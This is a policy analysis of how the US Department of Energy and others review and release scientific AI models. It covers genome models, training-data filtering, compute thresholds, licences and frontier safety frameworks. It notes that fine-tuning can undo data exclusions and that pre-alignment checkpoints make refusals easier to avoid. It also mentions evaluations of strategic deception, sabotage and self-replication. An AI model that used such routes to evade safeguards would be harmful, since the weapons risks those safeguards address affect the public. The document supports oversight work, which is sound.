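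A laboratory can thus train a model on data from dangerous viruses and publish the weights without triggering any of the first three rules. Whether the 2026 policy applies is less clear. It counts genomics and bioinformatics as life-science research, and it requires institutions to evaluate all such research against its definitions. A team training a genome model at a DOE laboratory therefore probably has to complete the written statement, even if only to report that the project involves no biological agent.

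Work that is "not prohibited" may still be reviewed. Under the policy, scientists are to consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones, and institutions are to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. A cautious laboratory could read the instruction on releasing information as covering model weights, but a laboratory in a hurry could read it as covering only documents. The policy also gives no test for deciding when a model is dangerous.

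Under the exception for entities of concern, the policy prohibits federal funding for even a harmless crop-gene model if an American laboratory trains it with an institute in a country of concern. But neither the policy nor export control stops that institute from downloading the weights of a much riskier model that the laboratory trains by itself and publishes.

### GenSLMs

Argonne National Laboratory and its partners built GenSLMs in 2022 to track how the virus that causes Covid-19 was evolving and to spot worrying new variants sooner. They first trained the model on more than 110 million genes from bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, then fine-tuned it on 1.5 million genomes of the virus.

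The US dual-use policies of the time covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins. The list did not include the Covid-19 virus, and training a model is not an experiment with an agent. Scientists who grew the live virus to see which mutations helped it escape antibodies would have needed high containment and a biosafety committee's approval, but the GenSLMs team needed neither to study related questions on a supercomputer.

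This difference is reasonable for accidents, because a file can't infect anyone. It is less reasonable for misuse, where the knowledge itself can be dangerous. Still, GenSLMs probably gave little help to anyone with bad intentions. Its viral data came from genomes that laboratories around the world had already sequenced from patients, and learning which variants have appeared in nature is very different from designing a more dangerous one. It is unclear whether anyone made this argument in a formal misuse review before the team published its work.

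Other projects are now extending GenSLMs, including one at the University of Illinois, which has a DOE award under the Genesis Mission. That project includes a new genome language model built on the Argonne platform, with intended uses that include improving microbial strains and their chemical pathways. A reviewer would want to know whether the Illinois team starts from the version trained only on microbial genes or the one also trained on the virus, because a new model can retain what the earlier one learned.

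Another project at Argonne aims to build a genome model that covers "all domains of life" and can analyse whole chromosomes. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Predicting Evolutionary Pathways with Foundational Genome-Scale Language Models* lists energy, environmental and biosecurity applications as DOE's reasons for wanting such a model. Biologists don't usually count viruses as part of any domain of life, so it is unclear whether the training data include them, which is probably the most important fact about the dataset for a misuse reviewer.

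### FAMOUS

DOE's current biology team is called FAMOUS (Foundational AI Models for Optimizing and Understanding Biological Systems). Douglas Mans of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) leads the team, which is one of the 16 early model teams (Department of Energy, 2026). According to PNNL's *ModCon Projects*, FAMOUS is meant to turn biology into "the ultimate design and manufacturing engine".

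Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) probably describes the same project, since the consortium's early list has only one general biology team. The project involves scientists from OPAL, a DOE programme that uses robots, AI agents and shared data to speed up biotechnology, from finding genes to selling products. They plan to build general-purpose biology models that other scientists can adapt with further training. Eventually, these models are meant to control AI agents that manage investigations by themselves.

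DOE and its laboratories have published the project's aims, leaders and partners. It is unclear whether or how they review FAMOUS for misuse, and the same is true of GenSLMs. PNNL and Berkeley Lab both have experienced biosafety staff, who may well be involved already.

FAMOUS is computational work as long as it only predicts and designs. If it is connected to a robotic laboratory that builds its designs, the 2026 policy applies as soon as a proposal includes plans for work that could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. This is very unlikely for a microbe that makes fuel. But the policy is written for a scientist who writes a proposal, names the agent and signs a statement before the work begins. An AI agent that chooses each experiment based on the last result could move from a harmless project to a worrying one between two annual reviews. The policy also requires scientists to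 evaluate their research continuously, and DOE could satisfy this requirement by programming the robots to stop and ask a person before they make any new kind of change to an organism.

### Training data in place of containment

Containment keeps a pathogen away from people, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to keep information about pathogens out of its training data. The Swiss Apertus project filtered the training data for its first language model, although the filters weren't designed to remove weapons knowledge. Developers of biological models can filter much more precisely because sequence databases label each genome with its source organism.

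The best-known example is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It isn't a government model, but it is the kind DOE wants to build. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than nine trillion nucleotides, according to BioAtlas' *Genome-scale generative biology* (2026). It can take in a million nucleotides at once, more than many bacterial genomes contain.

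Arc left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. It kept viruses that infect only bacteria. The team also checked that the model gave no useful answers about the excluded viruses. Because Arc published the training data as well as the weights, outsiders can confirm the exclusion.

Excluding viral data from training has an advantage over refusal training, because removing a model's refusals exposes much less if the model was never trained on viruses. But anyone with the weights can train the model further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. After a little further training, the model predicted viral sequences of an excluded type about as well as the harmless sequences from its original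 training. The paper concludes that the data filter was not tamper-resistant in this setting.

That result shows that exclusion can't be the only safeguard for an open-weight model, but it doesn't show that the altered model is dangerous. The test measured perplexity, or how well a model predicts a sequence. Predicting the next letters of a viral genome is much easier than designing a virus that works. BioAtlas similarly notes that generated genomes can look plausible without being viable or functional.

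*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is designed to measure how much work it takes to undo the exclusion in protein models. It gives filtered models further training and compares them with unfiltered models of the same size. If recovering the capability takes nearly as much work as training from scratch, the filter has been effective. A laboratory that copies this design needs someone to train the unfiltered model first and then guard it.

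Some laboratories also can't exclude hazardous data from training. Arc could leave out human viruses because Evo 2 is useful without them, and FAMOUS could probably do the same without losing much usefulness if its main purpose is biotechnology. GenSLMs needed viral data because its purpose was to model the virus. A laboratory building a model for vaccine design or outbreak tracking has to accept that the model will contain some hazardous knowledge and rely on other safeguards, such as careful testing or limits on who gets the weights.

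### Grading biological data by risk

A hostile user needs the data to put excluded knowledge back into a model, which is the main argument for controlling data at the source as well as in the training set. Some researchers have proposed "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. Controls would tighten for the small share that could teach a model how changes to a pathogen affect its spread, severity or ability to evade immunity. Scientists could still use the most sensitive data, but only after vetting and on secure computers.

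*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biotechnology and security, treats governing biological data and governing biological AI tools as separate parts of prevention. This makes sense because data controls can work before anyone trains a model and can affect every developer at once, whereas controls on a tool have to start again with each new model.

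One objection to a grading system is that most of the data are already public. Scientists have shared the genomes of dangerous viruses for decades, partly so that others can make tests and vaccines, and no one can withdraw the copies. Restricting new genomes could also slow the response to an outbreak, when sharing them quickly matters most.

The objection is strong for genomes. It is weaker for measurements of how particular changes affect a pathogen, because these measurements require laboratory work and are far fewer. It is weakest for data that don't exist yet. DOE's robotic laboratories are supposed to produce biological measurements in large quantities, and DOE can grade them before anyone outside has a copy.

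The Department of Energy's model-building consortium already has a datasheet template that could include a biological risk grade. The datasheets are detailed documents that accompany the consortium's best published datasets and cover intended use, limitations and ethical considerations. The department wants people to write them, although software may help with a first draft. Kjiersten Fagnan of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is the consortium's data liaison for FAMOUS. Adding a risk grade to each biological datasheet would take little work, and a team could then filter its training data by grade instead of deciding case by case. Agreeing on the grades would be harder, because a dataset that is harmless alone may become sensitive when combined with others.

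### Evo 2 and the old compute threshold

For about 15 months, the US government used a different way to pick out biological models, based on how much computing went into them. Under Executive Order 14110, the reporting line for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ operations. With each nucleotide counted as one token, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (40 × 10⁹ parameters) × (9 × 10¹² nucleotides) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

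The largest Evo 2 model used about 22 times as much training compute as the biological threshold, but only about 1/46 of the general threshold of 10²⁶. Without the lower threshold, the government would have had no reason to ask about it. The 7-billion-parameter version was almost exactly at the biological threshold.

It is unclear whether Arc, a non-profit institute whose model was trained only on DNA, ever had to report under the order, which President Trump revoked a month before Arc released the model.

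The threshold was simple to apply, but the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to whether it has learned from human pathogens. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with one billion parameters on 1.5 million genomes of the Covid-19 virus, each about 30,000 letters long. One pass through the data takes 6 × 10⁹ × 4.5 × 10¹⁰, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰, operations. This is roughly 370 times below the threshold, even though the model was trained only on a human pathogen. Evo 2 was far above the threshold, even though every such virus had been removed from its training data. The further training that undoes an exclusion also adds far too little computing to trigger a threshold like this.

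Compute is still somewhat useful as a first filter, because a model needs scale to learn general rules of biology, and a general model is a better starting point for misuse. But a biological model's training data is the most important thing for a reviewer to check.

### What carries over from biosafety

Of the biosafety rules, review before work starts is the easiest to apply to biological models. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must consider the risks before they apply for funding, when their plans are still easy to change. The equivalent for a model is a review of the proposed training data before the first run. At that stage the team can exclude a virus family in an afternoon, but after training it would have to train the model again. An early review can't predict everything a model will learn to do, so the laboratory would need a second review before release. Biology experiments can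 also turn out unexpectedly. If a project turns out to be possible dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A model team could follow the same rule when a test reveals a possibly dangerous capability.

Local committees could also review models, with some changes. Every institution that receives federal life-science money must have a review committee by mid-January 2027, so DOE laboratories wouldn't have to invent one. Committee members must not have a conflict of interest with the research they review, which makes the committee more independent than a model team that runs its own safety software and reads its own report. However, most members will know biology better than machine learning and might not realise that an exclusion can be undone. The national review body could have the same gap. The U.S. government lists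 more than a dozen fields that its members should cover, including cybersecurity and ethics but not AI, though the body can add others.

One less prominent rule worth copying lets the national body audit up to a quarter of all negative statements each year, meaning those in which a scientist said the policy didn't apply. Model developers have no such check. When authors answer "not applicable" to the misuse question on the NeurIPS checklist, usually nobody checks later whether they were right. Auditing even one in ten of those answers would give authors a reason to think before answering.

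Biosafety levels work because a pathogen's hazards are fairly stable and microbiologists broadly agree about them. Laboratories can grade data in a similar way. A grade for a finished model is less reliable, because someone can later change what the model does by fine-tuning it.

Biosafety rules based on lists of agents don't work well for biological models. A model trained on thousands of species learns patterns that apply to organisms on no list, and it can propose sequences that don't exist in nature. The government has dropped the list from its policy on high-risk research, even for work with real microbes. Lists are still useful for deciding which genomes to exclude from training, but not for determining what the trained model can do.

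Physical containment can't be applied to a published model. A level 4 laboratory can study Ebola for years because the virus stays in the building. If a sample goes to another laboratory, the select-agent rules require both to keep records, so officials know who has it and can order them to destroy it. Nobody has such a record for downloaded weights, and copies need no special storage. Once a biological model is public, the remaining physical barrier comes when someone tries to turn its output into DNA. Synthesis screening is therefore more important to a laboratory that publishes biological models than to one that keeps them private, even though the publishing laboratory can't control how well suppliers screen orders.

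## Publishing a model: open release, restricted access and licences

A laboratory that is legally allowed to publish a model still has to choose how much of it to release and on what terms.

### Forms of release

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | Can the laboratory withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description and results | It never gave the model out |
| Hosted service | Answers to their queries | Yes, by switching off the service |
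| Download for vetted users | The weights, under an agreement | Partly: it can demand deletion but can't easily check |
| Open weights | The weights | No |
| Fully open model | The weights, training data, code and recipe | No |

Managed access includes both hosted services and vetted downloads. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre, lists among its resources for the mission an inference service that hosts a range of large language models for researchers. A laboratory can also combine a hosted service with open release. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS runs Apertus 1.5 as a service for its own users and the Swiss academic community, and anyone can also download the model (CSCS, 2026).

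In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, after three days of complaints that it confidently wrote nonsense. The model's weights could still be downloaded. Limiting downloads to vetted users gives the developer more control, but only while those users keep to the agreement. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week.

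The forms at the top of the table can also give others enough to imitate or rebuild a model. People can record a hosted model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The Apertus project used it on its own models to help make Apertus Mini, a suite of 16 compact versions. Someone who distilled another laboratory's hosted model would still have the imitation after the service closed. A paper may be enough to rebuild a very small model. For example, a team with access to the right simulator could rebuild a fusion surrogate in a few days from a good description of it.

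### Review at a DOE laboratory

The publication process at DOE laboratories long predates foundation models. A scientist submits a paper for release review, and staff check it for classified information, export-controlled technology, inventions the laboratory may want to patent, and other people's confidential data. Software goes through similar checks, along with a decision about ownership. The contractor that runs the laboratory can usually release code under an open-source licence after it notifies the DOE office that paid for the work, though it sometimes needs that office's approval.

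The laboratory also sends a record to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which catalogues the department's reports, papers, datasets and software. The record helps people find and cite the work, but it doesn't mean that anyone at OSTI has assessed the risks.

A model's weights are hard to classify because they are stored like data but work like software. It is unclear whether laboratories consistently treat them as either. The classification could matter if a team gets approval for a paper about a model and assumes it also covers the weights.

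Nearly all of these checks concern whether the laboratory has the right to publish, and a reviewer can complete them without running the model. No public document lists a misuse test as a standard step, though a reviewer could presumably ask for one.

Model cards come closer to describing what a model can do. The consortium's inventory of more than 330 cards covers models from the wider AI community as well as the Department of Energy's own. A card can also describe a model that is never released outside the laboratory, so the inventory isn't a count of the department's releases. A card doesn't seem to be a general condition of publication, because teams that apply for Genesis funding can produce cards "if relevant and authorized".

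About 300 of the cards also supply information to a tool called the AI Discovery Engine. Users describe a problem in ordinary language, and the tool assembles a workflow from DOE and NNSA models. If a team leaves the safety entry on its card blank, the tool presumably cannot warn users about a risky combination.

An agreement with an outside partner may settle how open a model can be before the team finishes building it. DOE has separate standard agreements for open and non-open projects, an addendum for proprietary or sensitive data, and a data-use plan intended partly to lower the risk of unauthorised release. The choice between the agreements depends on the data and who owns it, and has little to do with the risk of misuse. A hazardous model trained on public papers, for example, could use the open agreement.

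The department wants to speed this process up. In April 2026 the consortium said one of its next steps was to find ways to reduce "duplicative efforts", and gave DOE reviews and the vetting of foreign researchers as examples. Removing a second review that covers the same questions as the first should do no harm, and the time saved could be spent on a capability test.

### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) will probably be the first large language model that DOE helps to publish with open weights. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), published on 22 July, announced it as a joint project between the department and Arcee, a San Francisco company that builds open-weight models. Arcee described GS1 as "trillion-parameter-class" and promised to release it "later this year". It will build on the next generation of the company's Trinity models. The largest existing Trinity model has 400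 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*).

On 7 August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, with GS1 as its first model. The initiative is meant to produce open-weight models that laboratories, companies and universities can adapt to fields such as fusion, materials and biology.

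According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing power, curates the training data, trains the model, and conducts "evaluation and release". DOE scientists supply material, choose representative research tasks, design evaluations and validate the results.

It is unclear who will have the final say on publication, or whether anyone is responsible for looking for misuse. Arcee has a commercial interest in a prompt release, since its business is open models and investors valued it at more than $1 billion in September. DOE also wants the model released, because it has presented GS1 as the first in a series.

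GS1 will learn partly from "workbenches", which reconstruct pieces of real research, including the code, tools, logs, partial results and failures. The first subjects are modernising supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running series of simulations, materials science and energy systems. Biology isn't among them, although the wider initiative includes it. The code work deserves the most attention in a misuse review because it could also make the model better at finding software flaws.

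### Five gates for contributed material

DOE has invited universities, laboratories, companies and non-profits to contribute to GS1. They can offer text, code and data for the early stages of training, or worked examples, research environments and tests for the later ones. On its contribution portal, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists five gates that each application must pass:

1. scientific fit
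2. rights and handling
3. expert and evaluation readiness
4. technical integration
5. final program selection

None of the gates explicitly covers misuse. Reviewers could raise it under "rights and handling", where applicants state how others may handle their material, but applicants won't mention a danger they haven't noticed. Final selection is broad enough to cover almost anything. DOE runs the review with input from universities, national laboratories and companies. Its reviewers may well have more detailed criteria than those published on the portal.

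The application form collects only descriptions and metadata. This protects confidential data, but reviewers initially judge material they haven't seen. In the first round, applications for early training data closed on 14 August, and selected contributors had to deliver by 28 August. Two weeks is a short time to choose the material, and a hazard review would also have to fit within it.

Arcee says that DOE's own materials will enter the programme only after the department's release review. That should keep out classified and export-controlled documents. It is unclear whether material from universities and companies gets an equivalent check. The review also assesses each item separately, although a model learns from all of them together.

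All five gates apply to material that goes into the model. DOE and Arcee don't appear to have published any gate for the finished weights. A simple first step would be to add a question to the application form about whether the material could teach a model something hazardous that it couldn't learn from public sources.

### Human approval and the promised release

The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises that "People will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication, and resource use." This applies to the work Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) does, rather than to the release of the model itself. For example, if GS1 drafts a report on an experiment, a person will decide whether to publish it. The model will operate inside a controlled system that runs approved tools in isolated environments and records its prompts, code changes and conclusions.

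Controls such as approval steps and audit logs belong to the system around the model, so somebody who downloads the weights can run them with different software and no approval step. DOE accepts that open-weight models still need permissions, evaluations and audit logs, and leaves each institution that uses the model to design and enforce its own. This is reasonable for Oak Ridge or a university, but it offers no protection against a user who doesn't want any controls.

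DOE and Arcee promise to release GS1's weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration materials. They haven't promised to publish the training data, and contributors keep ownership of what they share, so GS1 would be open-weight rather than fully open. Outsiders may get a description of the data, since DOE wants the initiative's models to have "transparent provenance".

As of early December, GS1 did not appear to have been released, and there was no public sign of a licence or test results. Arcee had less than a month left to meet its own schedule. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* reported in August that GS1 was under development. In late October, the U.S. Department of Energy described its open models only as announced, on a page of resources for the mission. In mid-November, Arcee AI's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*,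 offered three Trinity models for use but listed GS1 only as an announcement.

The forthcoming technical report may include misuse tests. But if DOE and Arcee publish it along with the weights, outsiders will learn the results only when it is too late to object to the release.

### Release terms for Apertus and BLOOM

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows research and commercial use. The project lists five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values. "Open values" means that the project publishes the charter it used to guide the model's behaviour.

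According to Xu and colleagues, people download the final models through a gate on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The gate records that they accept an acceptable-use policy and lets the project send them updates, which is useful for warning them about a fault. But it is much weaker than vetting, because someone who intends to break the policy can still click to accept it.

The project also publishes checkpoints from each stage of training, under the same licence and gate. Researchers can use these to find when a behaviour first appears. The checkpoints also make refusals even easier to avoid, because a user can download a version from before alignment, which refuses far less often. Publishing these versions is consistent with the project's view that the model's limited abilities are the main defence against misuse.

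Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone pass on copies and, unlike the policy, doesn't limit what people use them for. Someone who gets a copy from another user may never see the policy, and it is doubtful whether it would bind them.

The BigScience project restricts the use of BLOOM, its language model with 176 billion parameters, through the model's licence. The project trained BLOOM in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and the company Hugging Face coordinated the work. BLOOM's Responsible AI License bans 13 uses, including harassment, medical advice and predictions for law enforcement. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version has to pass on the same restrictions.

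None of the 13 bans in BLOOM's licence mentions weapons, although the list also rules out anything illegal. The bans mostly cover ways companies and public authorities might misuse a chatbot. Some would also prevent good uses, such as a hospital project testing whether the model can help explain laboratory results. BLOOM isn't open source under the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, because its licence restricts fields of use.

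### What terms achieve once copies circulate

In BLOOM's licence, the developers reserve the right to restrict misuse remotely and ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But they can't disable a copy of the model on someone else's computer, and they usually can't see how that person uses it. To enforce a ban, they would have to discover the violation, identify the user, and bring a case in a court with jurisdiction over that user. It is unclear whether anyone has enforced BLOOM's restrictions this way.

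A developer can ban military use in a model's licence but has little power to enforce the ban against a state. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for a tool with potential military uses. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

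Licence terms mainly affect people who want to stay within the law. A company's lawyers will read the licence before the company builds a product on the model, and a hospital won't want to defend a breach in court. The terms also give platforms such as Hugging Face clear grounds to remove an altered copy that breaches them, which makes the copy harder to find, even if it remains available elsewhere. But someone planning a chemical attack is already risking a long prison sentence, so the added risk of breaching a licence is unlikely to deter them.

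A government laboratory may also have a weaker legal basis for such terms than a company does. These licences rely largely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify for it, since a training process generates them. Work that US federal employees produce as part of their jobs has no domestic copyright, which would affect a model built by the federal staff of the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The contractor-run laboratories can normally claim copyright in what their staff write.

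When deciding whether to publish a model, a laboratory should not count on the licence to prevent misuse that could cause mass harm. Licence terms are still worth having to limit everyday abuses and to keep in touch with users.

### The case for openness by default

Supporters of open release argue that a publicly funded model should be open unless there is a good reason to close it. Their usual reasons are public funding, reproducibility, independence from suppliers, and competition with Chinese models.

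Taxpayers have a fair claim to benefit from the models they pay for, and DOE describes its planned models as a "shared public asset". Apertus already provides some public benefit. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

Paying for research gives people a claim to its benefits, but not necessarily to the model itself. The public also pays for nuclear-weapon designs and doesn't expect access to them. A free hosted service can deliver many of the benefits, but not all, since the Ticino translators need a model that runs under the canton's control. GS1 also has contributors other than the public. Arcee is securing the computing power, and outside organisations are supplying data.

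**Reproducibility.** Scientists should be able to check each other's results, and they can't do this properly if a company changes or retires the model they used. Open release has also helped people find faults. Researchers tried to train a detector for hallucinations (confident false statements) on the internal activity of Apertus 8B. The method had worked on a Llama model of the same size, but it failed on Apertus. They traced the failure to activity that grew roughly a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. Correcting for this made the detector work well, and the Apertus team says it revisited part of its training method as a result.

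Open weights let people examine a model but not reproduce it. Reproducing it also requires the training data, which DOE and Arcee haven't promised for GS1, and a great deal of computing power. The main training runs for Apertus 1.5 took about two million GPU-hours, even though they started from the finished 1.0 models. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating them would cost about $4 million. Many useful checks need only a fixed copy of the weights, which a laboratory could give to vetted researchers, but the laboratory would then be choosing who checks its model.

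In Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, Misha Laskin, the chief executive of Reflection AI, said, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." This is an overstatement, since researchers at Los Alamos used OpenAI's closed o3 model for a wide range of science. Laskin is right that scientists can study and customise an open model more thoroughly, but Reflection has an interest in the argument because it is supplying models to the national laboratories.

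A laboratory may need to be independent of suppliers so that it can keep the same version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field, and run it without a connection to a company's servers. A hosted model can also become unavailable for political reasons, as happened when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

This is a strong argument for letting a laboratory hold the weights, but they need not be public. A private licence could provide the same security, and OpenAI has already delivered weights to Los Alamos. Publication matters more to smaller institutions, such as cantons and local newspapers, which have little chance of negotiating a private copy. Even with open weights, users still depend on the developer for the next version. When Axios reported on Reflection's partnership with DOE, the company had not yet released a public frontier open-weight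 model.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said the United States had "kind of dropped the ball on open source", as Dina reported. Arcee praises the Chinese laboratories' work but argues that institutions with sensitive data should care who trained a model and which country's laws apply to the developer. It believes restrictions on foreign models help only slightly and that the lasting solution is to build better American ones.

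An American model with open weights would give laboratories that choice. Chinese laboratories would also get a free copy, including whatever the model had learned from DOE's data, because export rules don't cover published weights. If the aim is mainly to give American institutions an alternative, DOE could achieve much of it by offering the model only to them, though that would do less to make American models a standard that people elsewhere build on.

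Supporters sometimes add that publishing a model does little harm when equally capable Chinese models are already public. This is often true of a general chatbot, and the Apertus tests broadly support it for that model. The argument is much less convincing for GS1. DOE especially wants training material on research workflows that standard AI evaluations represent poorly, and some of what GS1 learns from it may not be available in any other model.

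### Openness with exceptions

Many supporters of open release accept some exceptions. The European Union asks researchers it funds to make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". This is the right starting point, but a laboratory needs a test for what counts as "necessary" before it can apply the principle to a model.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a more specific version for open-weight models. It recommended against restricting the models then available and said the government should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the risks grew. Much like the uplift test, its approach focused on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to that already posed by closed models and other technology.

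The Apertus project follows a similar approach in practice, since it publishes almost everything but lets a likely and severe risk block a release.

Open release after a short misuse check is probably the right default for most laboratory models. A weather model or a small materials model can greatly benefit science, and keeping it private would protect very little. This default is harder to defend for a large general model with unusual training data. If nobody has tested such a model, a lack of evidence of danger isn't a good reason to publish it.

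An exception can also cover only part of a model. Suppose testing shows that one set of workbenches has made GS1 much better at finding flaws in industrial control software. Arcee could train and publish a version without those workbenches, while DOE hosted the more capable version for vetted researchers. The two organisations would need to test early enough to leave time for retraining.

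## Advance commitments and the power to stop a release

An early test helps only if somebody can act on a bad result. By the time developers finish a model, they have usually spent a lot of money and promised a release, so nearly everyone involved has a reason to call the result acceptable. Commercial frontier labs try to counter this by publishing safety frameworks, which are rules written in advance about which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

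### The parts of a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has the five parts that most such frameworks share.

- **Capability thresholds.** Anthropic names four. The simplest is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The others are help with novel weapons of this kind, sabotage by a misaligned AI system in a high-stakes setting, and the automation of research.
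- **Tests.** The policy leaves these open. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.
- **Safeguards.** For the first threshold they include filters on conversations, exemptions for vetted users, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and controls on the weights.
- **A decision-maker.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, have the final say. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after they have decided.
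- **A published report.** Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive it without redactions, so they can object if the public version misleads.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, presents its argument as eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong.

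OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic design with different subjects.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the thresholds | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability | Critical Capability Levels |
| Subjects | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
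| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

All three companies wrote their frameworks mainly for models they host. Conversation filters and exemptions for vetted users no longer control how a model is used once anyone can download the weights. When a model crosses a threshold, a laboratory that publishes its weights can only retrain it without the hazardous data, restrict who gets it, or withhold it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* specifically for open-weight models. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University.

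### What crossing a threshold changes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the first weapons threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. In both cases the threshold changed the terms of the release but didn't prevent it.

The company can also narrow the rule just before it applies, which makes the commitment weaker than it appears. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it amended the policy on 14 May 2025, about a week before the Opus 4 release, so that the required security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible, since stopping such insiders is extremely hard.

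Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new version separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

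This version has since been applied to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to double, plausibly because of automation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the company's August assessment using a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

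On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the research.

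Under the policy, meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory when the public risk report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, but it doesn't stop a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It is unclear how much the threshold contributed to the decision. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause for any reason, so the pause is good evidence that the company's leaders can stop a release but weak evidence that the framework makes them do so.

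### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI in July 2025. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that a model must not cross. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results of the laboratory applying the framework to models from many developers. Concordia ran the biological and chemical evaluations. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

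A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It adds harder cyber scenarios and tests of whether one language model can persuade another. It also studies how agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and proposes remedies. The five areas do not include chemical and biological weapons, a strange omission for a laboratory that publishes science models.

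In the same month as its framework, the laboratory released Intern-S1, which anyone may download under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model has about 241 billion parameters, and roughly half of the five trillion tokens in its additional training came from scientific data. The laboratory reported that Intern-S1 beat leading closed models at tasks such as planning how to synthesise a molecule. In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters.

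A chemical yellow line should catch a model that leads at synthesis planning. It is unclear whether the laboratory checked either Intern model against its lines before release, or who could have stopped the release if the result had been red. Comparing many developers' models is useful research, but it doesn't bind the laboratory's own release team.

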